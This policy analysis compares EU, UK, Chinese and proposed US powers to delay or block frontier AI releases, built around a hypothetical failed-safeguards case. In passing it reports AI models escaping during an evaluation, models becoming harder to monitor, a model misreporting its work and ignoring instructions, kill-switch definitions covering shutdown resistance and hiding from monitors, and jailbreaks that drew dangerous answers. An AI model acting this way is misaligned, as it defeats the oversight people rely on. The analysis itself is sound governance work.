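A provider has the most protection under the implementing regulation when it faces a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It must also show the provider the documents mentioned in those findings, with other people's secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the provider can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but neither they nor the provider can see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

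A restriction or recall can come much faster, because the Commission may use its Article 93 powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. The provider's minimum rights come from EU product safety law. The Commission must give exact reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

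A provider can then ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the measure, usually within two months and ten days. The court reviews only acts with binding legal effects. An invitation to a dialogue would not qualify, but an Article 93 request should, because ignoring it exposes the company to a fine. The court can replace a fine with its own figure, including a higher one, but it reviews a restriction only for legality. Judges give the Commission some room on technical questions, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) the Court of Justice said they must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and capable of supporting the conclusion. A developer with a strong objection to the test method would start by challenging the evidence on those grounds.

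An older case about animal feed is less encouraging for developers. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used to speed up animal growth, for fear that it would breed resistant bacteria in people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the authorities may act before the science is settled, as long as they have assessed the risk properly and it is more than hypothetical. A disputed safety test of an AI model could fit that description fairly well.

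Pfizer had also asked the court to suspend the ban while the case continued, and the court's president refused. Suing in Luxembourg does not automatically suspend a measure, so the company has to apply for interim relief and show that it has an arguable case, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it. The president can grant a short suspension within days, even before the Commission has replied.

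Lost sales rarely count as irreparable harm, because money can make up for them later. A developer might have a stronger argument that it would permanently lose its place in a fast-moving market, but the balance of interests could still go against it. In 2023 Amazon persuaded the president of the General Court to suspend its duty to publish a register of its advertisements. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision, accepting that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm but giving more weight to the public interest. A company that wanted to sell a model whose safeguards against biological weapons had failed would have a weaker case than Amazon had.

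### What the AI Office has done since August

Before its powers began, the Commission had to rely on goodwill. By May 2026 it had held several meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). A spokesperson said that after August the Commission would make sure it got access if necessary.

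The Commission sent its first formal questions in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor use after release. More than 30 other companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data. In September a Commission spokesman said that providers needed to get their most advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission was building its own secure test environments.

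On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, which models caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

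The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. It has not announced an evaluation of a model under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

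Four months is not long for a new regulator, and under the Act the Commission is meant to ask questions first. But some groups want it to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which several of these groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support every step up to removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

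A possible shortage of staff and tension with the United States may hold the Commission back. Lawfare cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and according to Bloomberg, the investigations are likely to increase the tension. An order to withdraw a leading American model would increase it far more than a list of questions would. The Commission may still give such an order if it has strong evidence, but it will probably seek a negotiated solution first.

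### Dunmore 4 in Brussels

If Dunmore AI has signed the Code of Practice, it may have to send Pell's report to the AI Office, but it could plausibly wait the fourteen days until launch day to do so.

With thirteen days left, one of Pell's testers doesn't want to wait and reports the finding through the whistleblower tool. If Pell's contract is under American law, the tester should first ask a lawyer whether an American court would respect the European protection.

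The AI Office sends Dunmore questions and asks for access to the complete system. The Commission can insist on that access, which Pell could not do. But OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days to answer the questions of 6 November. Even if Dunmore replied in five days, the AI Office would have to consult the AI Board, find testers and run the test. An alert from the scientific panel would require dozens of busy experts to agree within the same few days.

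The most likely way to stop the launch in time is for Dunmore to agree to delay it. During a structured dialogue, Dunmore could offer to hold back the European release until the AI Office had tested the filters, and the Commission could make that commitment binding.

If Dunmore refused, the Commission could order an interim ban. It would have to show an apparent breach of Article 55, and its best evidence would be that Dunmore had a report of failed safeguards and no test of the filters it was relying on. Dunmore would challenge the ban in the EU courts in Luxembourg, arguing that Pell had tested the wrong version, that Dunmore couldn't break the rules with a model not yet on sale, and that the Commission had no power to order the ban. The last argument might eventually win the case. But to launch on time, Dunmore would need a judge to suspend the ban within days, and a judge would be reluctant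 to do so if the ban lasted only until a quick retest.

The Commission might well have done none of this by launch day and still be waiting for answers. It could then test Dunmore 4 while Europeans were using it and request its withdrawal if the filters failed. Even the interim ban would apply only in the EU, so Dunmore could still launch in New York and London on the planned date.

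## What British and Chinese authorities can do

London is the easiest of Dunmore's three launches because no British law makes a developer submit a frontier model for testing, and UK AISI cannot forbid a release. In China, a company needs the government's acceptance before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the regulator can withhold it. But the Chinese tests mostly cover political and other unlawful content, and barely address the danger that Pell found.

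### UK AISI's legal position

UK AISI is a team of civil servants and researchers. It was not created by an Act of Parliament, so ministers can move, shrink or close it without asking Parliament. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) places the institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that this department no longer exists.

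The UK AI Security Institute is well resourced but has no powers. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times profile, reports that it has roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government money, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The institute's testers got hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model after about six hours. They pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that the institute does not approve or ban models.

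The agreements with developers are voluntary. They give the institute access to models before deployment so that it can assess their abilities and risks, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In its public descriptions of the agreements, the government mentions no promise by developers to wait for the results or fix the problems the institute finds.

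When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Another minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer the following April and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform the government. Existing regulators have some strong powers. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block a service that seriously breaches the Online Safety Act. But neither is responsible for deciding whether a model gives amateurs too much help with biological weapons.

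On 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic, a peer told the House of Lords that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway, and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. In the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but neither accepted nor denied the peer's other claims, and again argued for relying on sector regulators.

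The peer's account and Anthropic's statement that no tester found a universal jailbreak can both be true, since a narrower jailbreak might still yield a dangerous recipe. Anthropic may also have fixed the problems the institute reported. The episode confirms that the company alone decided how much weight to give a British warning, but it doesn't prove that the company ignored it.

### September 2026: the institute loses access

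Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September, and did not give it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations received the model. In April, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview.

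British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain feared Washington alone would review frontier models. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the House of Commons. In the answer quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep the country safe, but he did not resolve the question of the missing model.

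The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee. Byrne (2026) had already complained, in a letter of 7 September titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute took almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, though he did not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute had therefore lost its privileged position, but Anthropic had not singled it out. De Zoete also pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Prioritising such models is reasonable, but developers decide which models the institute receives.

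On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners abroad saw the models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, had also helped persuade OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

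The request may not explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following the request, but the company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. After the June export order, Anthropic also had its own reason to be careful with foreign testers.

The institute regained access after some diplomacy. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said in the speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to retain access before release. He named no other model, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be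 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An evaluator without legal powers can thus lose access to evidence, as well as fail to get its findings acted on. UK AISI had money, skilled staff and good relations with the developers, but no enforceable right to the models when they stopped arriving. The usual argument against giving it such rights is that developers cooperate more freely with a helper than with a regulator. That argument has some merit, since companies have let the institute test versions with many of the ordinary restrictions removed. But it looks weaker after September, when cooperation failed for reasons unrelated to the institute's conduct.

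A British statute would also have been only a partial solution. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers for a model like Opus 5.5 would then have to choose between obeying British law and doing what the White House wanted. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because nobody in Britain could get it.

### Would a British bill change this?

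As of September 2026, the UK government had not introduced the general AI bill that observers had expected since 2024 (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*), but its tone had begun to change. In August, Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

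In the October speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement created no new regulatory power, set no timetable and placed no obligation on developers.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services and their suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI-related security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. But in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new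 clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. The clause could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model.

Smith interprets the clause as one that would give Britain a right to test models, which would have been useful in September. But the penalties Smith describes are for not complying with the government's demands. Unless the secondary legislation added a duty to pass, a developer could submit its model for testing, fail, and still release it.

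Other proposals go further, with less chance of success:

- The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko put down three amendments to the same bill on statutory powers for UK AISI.
- The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an emergency power to switch off data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Under the plan in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court.
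- Sobel also introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. As quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or circumvent "relevant human authorities". A chatbot with leaky filters would probably not qualify, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

The British government rejected the kill switch in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports, citing the BBC, that the government thought a block inside Britain would achieve little while the same systems remained available or under development elsewhere. This is a good objection if the danger is a model escaping human control in an American data centre. It is less convincing for ordinary misuse, because reducing the number of people with access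 reduces the number of potential attackers. The EU has also accepted the same territorial limit in its own law.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI's abilities might outrun human control, and quoted a letter from UK AISI to that effect. The institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham called for an international agreement in 2027 and offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*), which they are free to decline.

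### China's assessment and filing rules

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization" (translated by Carvao, 2026, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In practice, regulators apply the article to almost any chatbot open to the public.

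TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out the assessment, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 built on it. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

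The model must also pass two further tests of refusals. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

The provider may run the assessment itself or hire someone else to. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and can test the model with its own questions before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. A product that merely builds on an already filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

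### What happens after a failure

China's filing procedure comes from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. A provider files within ten working days after its service starts, so on paper the filing is not a licence. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a number if the papers are complete, or to explain why they are not. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an essay for a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) argues that officials turned this formality into a licensing regime by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

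Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to the press in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said that its model failed the first time for reasons nobody made clear. The staff asked people at other companies and guessed at what to change, and the model passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

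A company that launches without filing risks a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, it also risks suspension of the service. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. App stores help with enforcement. Apple, for example, removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect.

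The Interim Measures provide no appeal against a refusal. Under China's general administrative law, a company can usually ask for an official reconsideration within 60 days or sue within six months. It would have a respectable argument, because Chinese law does not let ministries create a licence through their own rules. But courts have not always treated a filing as a decision they can review. The CAC also shares its staff and leadership with an office of the Communist Party. A company that wants its next model accepted has good reason not to sue. No successful challenge to a refused filing is publicly known.

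### Catastrophic risk, internal use and published weights

TC260-003 mentions the risks that worry frontier evaluators. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length but is not binding. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, has larger fines and a new article that calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but it did not create a release test for dangerous capabilities.

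The Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore run an unfiled model internally, however dangerous it is. It is less clear whether the Measures cover published weights, because they regulate people who provide a service, including through an API, and posting a file for download does not obviously count. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model has to file, but a user in Brazil does not, so the Chinese system has little control over weights once they are published.

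In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model with published weights, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI had an interest in the result, and it tested downloaded weights without the filters in DeepSeek's own app. Even so, a regulator with the power to block the release had probably not made resistance to misuse a priority.

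### The price of each arrangement

An advantage of China's requirement for approval before release is that doubts about a product count against its developer. But the requirement also lets the state decide what a chatbot may tell more than a billion people about their government, and delay a product for unrelated reasons. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had held up AI features from Apple and Alibaba, and people familiar with the matter blamed the trade war with the United States.

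Loesel fears that American vetting would change in the same way, from asking about cyberweapons to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. China is a weaker precedent for this than it appears, because the Interim Measures included the duty to uphold "core socialist values" from the start. Officials did not add censorship to a neutral safety test, but the filing did gain force over time. That should still worry anyone designing an approval system, because a regulator that can delay a launch without giving reasons can enforce standards that appear in no law. Carvao is more moderate and accepts advance review if it is limited to a few clearly defined dangers, with deadlines and rights of appeal.

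Britain avoids the censorship problem because its institute can't block a model for any reason, including its opinions. It also hopes to get new models quickly. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The difference suggests that regulation holds back some releases, but not very many, and the British figure shows that a country can wait for models even without a release law. In exchange, Britain has no way to require a developer to test or repair a model.

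If Dunmore has an agreement with UK AISI, it could give the institute the complete system, including its filters, and the institute's testers might well settle Dunmore's argument with Pell before launch day. If they sided with Pell, they could tell Dunmore and warn ministers, and a minister could call the chief executive, but Dunmore could still launch in London on schedule. A Chinese rival with the same weakness would have to wait for its filing before launching an app in Beijing, but it might get one without anyone asking about pathogens. It could probably post the model's weights immediately.

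## Writing a blocking power into US law: the competing bills

As of early December 2026, Congress has not given any official the power to block a frontier model because it failed a safety evaluation. Several proposals would create that power, while a plan from OpenAI deliberately omits it. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, comes closest to banning release after an adverse finding, because a developer would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model. No proposal looks likely to become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

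The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), included in the table for comparison, would rely on licensed IVOs to assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who decides | What justifies a stop | If the evaluation is late | How the developer can fight back |
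|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer | Nothing; CAISI only recommends | The developer may release | No order to fight |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators | An agency or a court | One of four listed violations | Too little time for the evaluator is itself a violation | Fast court review |
| Draft AEGIS Act | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release goes ahead unless a judge stops it | Argue before the judge |
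| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Recommendations not carried out | The developer may release | Probably an ordinary lawsuit against the agency |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Disputed | The government, perhaps through a court | Undecided | Undecided | Federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody before release | Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | No evaluation required | Petition within 48 hours, or appeals court |
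| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release needs no prior approval | Court, after the order |

### OpenAI's plan for compulsory tests

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

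*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the result as a government testing team "wired to a disclosure requirement". That seems fair, though compulsory disclosure would be a real improvement. The public still doesn't know what officials found in GPT-5.6 last summer, and under this plan it would. Embarrassment might get an ordinary weakness fixed, but it protects poorly against a catastrophe, as Khan argues, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit undoes the harm.

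The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan worries that Congress could override laws like SB 53 long before CAISI has working tests for loss of control or self-improving AI. OpenAI says the federal framework should be in place first, but Congress could enact it years before anyone can run the tests, and developers would face very little regulation in the meantime.

### From Anthropic's framework to the AEGIS draft

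Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) says that there should be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and offers a menu of options. Under the main one, a government agency could act on any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and independent evaluation.
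2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The third violation would help an evaluator like Pell, which asked for the complete system and never got it. A developer could not benefit from limiting its evaluator's access and then calling the result unreliable.

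One of the optional safeguards would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. An official who thought a model was dangerous would have to point to one of the four violations. This limits political abuse, but a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no violation to act on. Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

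The framework is weaker on timing. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be months old, and the fourth violation concerns models already in use. The proposed remedies are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already deployed. An adverse finding could therefore block a developer's next model while the failed model remained in use.

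In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model.

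Under the draft, Commerce could not shut down a model by itself, even after deciding that the risk was imminent, Business Today notes. The draft would also bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that provision because it lost 18 days of sales to a Commerce order and fought the Pentagon in court. But the provision would protect other developers too, and Anthropic's experience in June is a reasonable argument for it.

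The 72 hours start when the assessment ends, regardless of when a model launches. If an evaluator finished its periodic review in March and the developer launched a new model in May, the evaluator might not examine that model until it was already on sale. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment before each major release.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

Under the AEGIS draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) criticized these thresholds, under which a risk of 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would not be enough to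 block a model.

The same joke could be made about any numerical limit, and no evaluator can predict deaths precisely enough to tell 49 from 51. AEGIS takes its figures from California's law, but California uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and report, while AEGIS would use them to decide when the government may step in. A limit that is sensible for assessment and reporting may be much too high for intervention, since regulators recall cars over far fewer than 50 deaths.

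The word "imminent" probably matters more than the numbers. California's definition and Anthropic's framework instead refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk. Before a launch, a judge could easily decide that the harm is not imminent, as in a private plaintiff's lawsuit. Commerce would reply that the risk becomes imminent on launch day. Congress could settle this by defining an imminent risk as, for example, one that would arise within a stated period after release.

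The published accounts of the draft also give no minimum probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people, and another is certain to contribute to 40 deaths. The first has a far higher expected toll, at 1,000 deaths, but a judge might call that risk speculative, while the second model could never qualify, however strong the evidence.

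An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework and contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The comparison with the framework is right about the numbers, because the framework recommended a definition in line with California's. It is less convincing about the trigger, because the framework would have let an agency act on a "significant" risk or an inadequate evaluation, without requiring that the risk be imminent. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, as calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

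### Review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version.

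The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to implement the agency's "recommendations" before deployment, so they would be more binding than the word suggests, as are the European Commission's "requests".

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier, less demanding Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would have created a testing programme at the Energy Department. Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that cooperated fully but failed the tests badly would still have met that condition.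 Requiring developers to take part is easier to enforce than requiring them to pass, because nobody has to agree on a pass mark.

Gottheimer's bill avoids this weakness by making the recommendations themselves a condition of release. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, so the NSA could presumably demand better safeguards against a fairly modest danger. But the review covers only weapons and cyber threats, so a model that misreports its own work or ignores its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, might pass easily.

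Private evaluators would have no formal veto either. Gottheimer says outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That argument is persuasive for classified cyber work, but clearances seem less important for a test like Pell's, in which amateurs try to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot.

### If the government runs out of time

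Under both OpenAI's blueprint and Gottheimer's bill, the developer may release the model if the government has not finished its review by the deadline. Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a more cautious alternative, a limited extension of the deadline. Congress could also keep the model off the market until the review is complete, but then an agency could block a launch indefinitely by doing nothing.

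A rule that favours release puts pressure on the agency to work quickly and on Congress to pay for enough staff. Khan estimates that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks the main difficulty would be hiring experts, because industry pays them much more. There are only about five frontier developers, so a well-funded agency could probably keep up with the work.

The rule also gives developers a reason to delay. If the clock starts when a model is submitted, the developer could send an incomplete version, argue about access for three weeks and leave the agency only a few days for testing. The clock should start only when the evaluator has the version that customers will use, with its safeguards, and should stop whenever the developer fails to answer a reasonable request.

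Officials could also get around the deadline by having the NSA recommend another month of tests on day 59. If that counts as completing the review, the right to release after 60 days would give the developer little protection. The final text would need to set out how specific a recommendation must be and how long the developer can be made to wait for it.

A default in favour of release is a tolerable risk for a hosted model, since an official can still act after launch if the law gives them the power. That default makes much less sense for published weights. A reasonable compromise would let hosted models go ahead when the review deadline passes, but require a finished review before anyone publishes the weights of a covered model.

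### Judge first or agency first

Under AEGIS, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before the developer lost anything, so the public would be exposed to a possibly dangerous model while the government prepared its case. Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, an official would issue the order, and the developer would have to challenge it in court while its product was off the market.

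Going to a judge first could still be quick, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in a real emergency, before hearing the other side. Presenting the evidence would be harder, because Commerce would have to explain a disputed technical test to a judge who may never have seen one, and some of the material might be classified. An unsure judge would probably leave the model on sale, because the government would carry the burden of proof.

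The June order against Anthropic shows the danger of the other approach, because the company negotiated while its models were off the market and the order ended before any judge had ruled on it. Anthropic's framework mentions a compromise that seems better than either approach. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional restriction, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could then act immediately but would have to justify the restriction in court soon afterwards. If judges decide that releasing a model counts as speech, this rule would also fit the Supreme Court's requirement in *Freedman v. Maryland* that censors go to court promptly. The length of the period matters a great deal, since a developer might accept a week but would treat two months as a ban.

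### Why a failed test would not trigger the kill switch

A failed safety evaluation normally wouldn't trigger the powers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, but the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Most safety evaluators do red-teaming, which means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

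Outside testing, the definition covers a system that interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than those in AEGIS, but the harm must already have happened.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and to the June case in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill's text does not fit either event very well. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation and so may not qualify as a covered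 incident. The government could argue that the test stopped being "controlled" when the models escaped. That is a good argument, but a clearer bill would make it unnecessary. The Anthropic case concerned weak safeguards, which alone do not qualify.

The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, this could exclude a new model on its launch day, although Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule.

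A test result could matter in one indirect way. The secretary would have to consider requiring developers to build graduated controls for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, and a failed evaluation could be such evidence. But the rule might only require developers to be able to slow or suspend the system. The emergency power to order a shutdown would still apply only after an incident had occurred.

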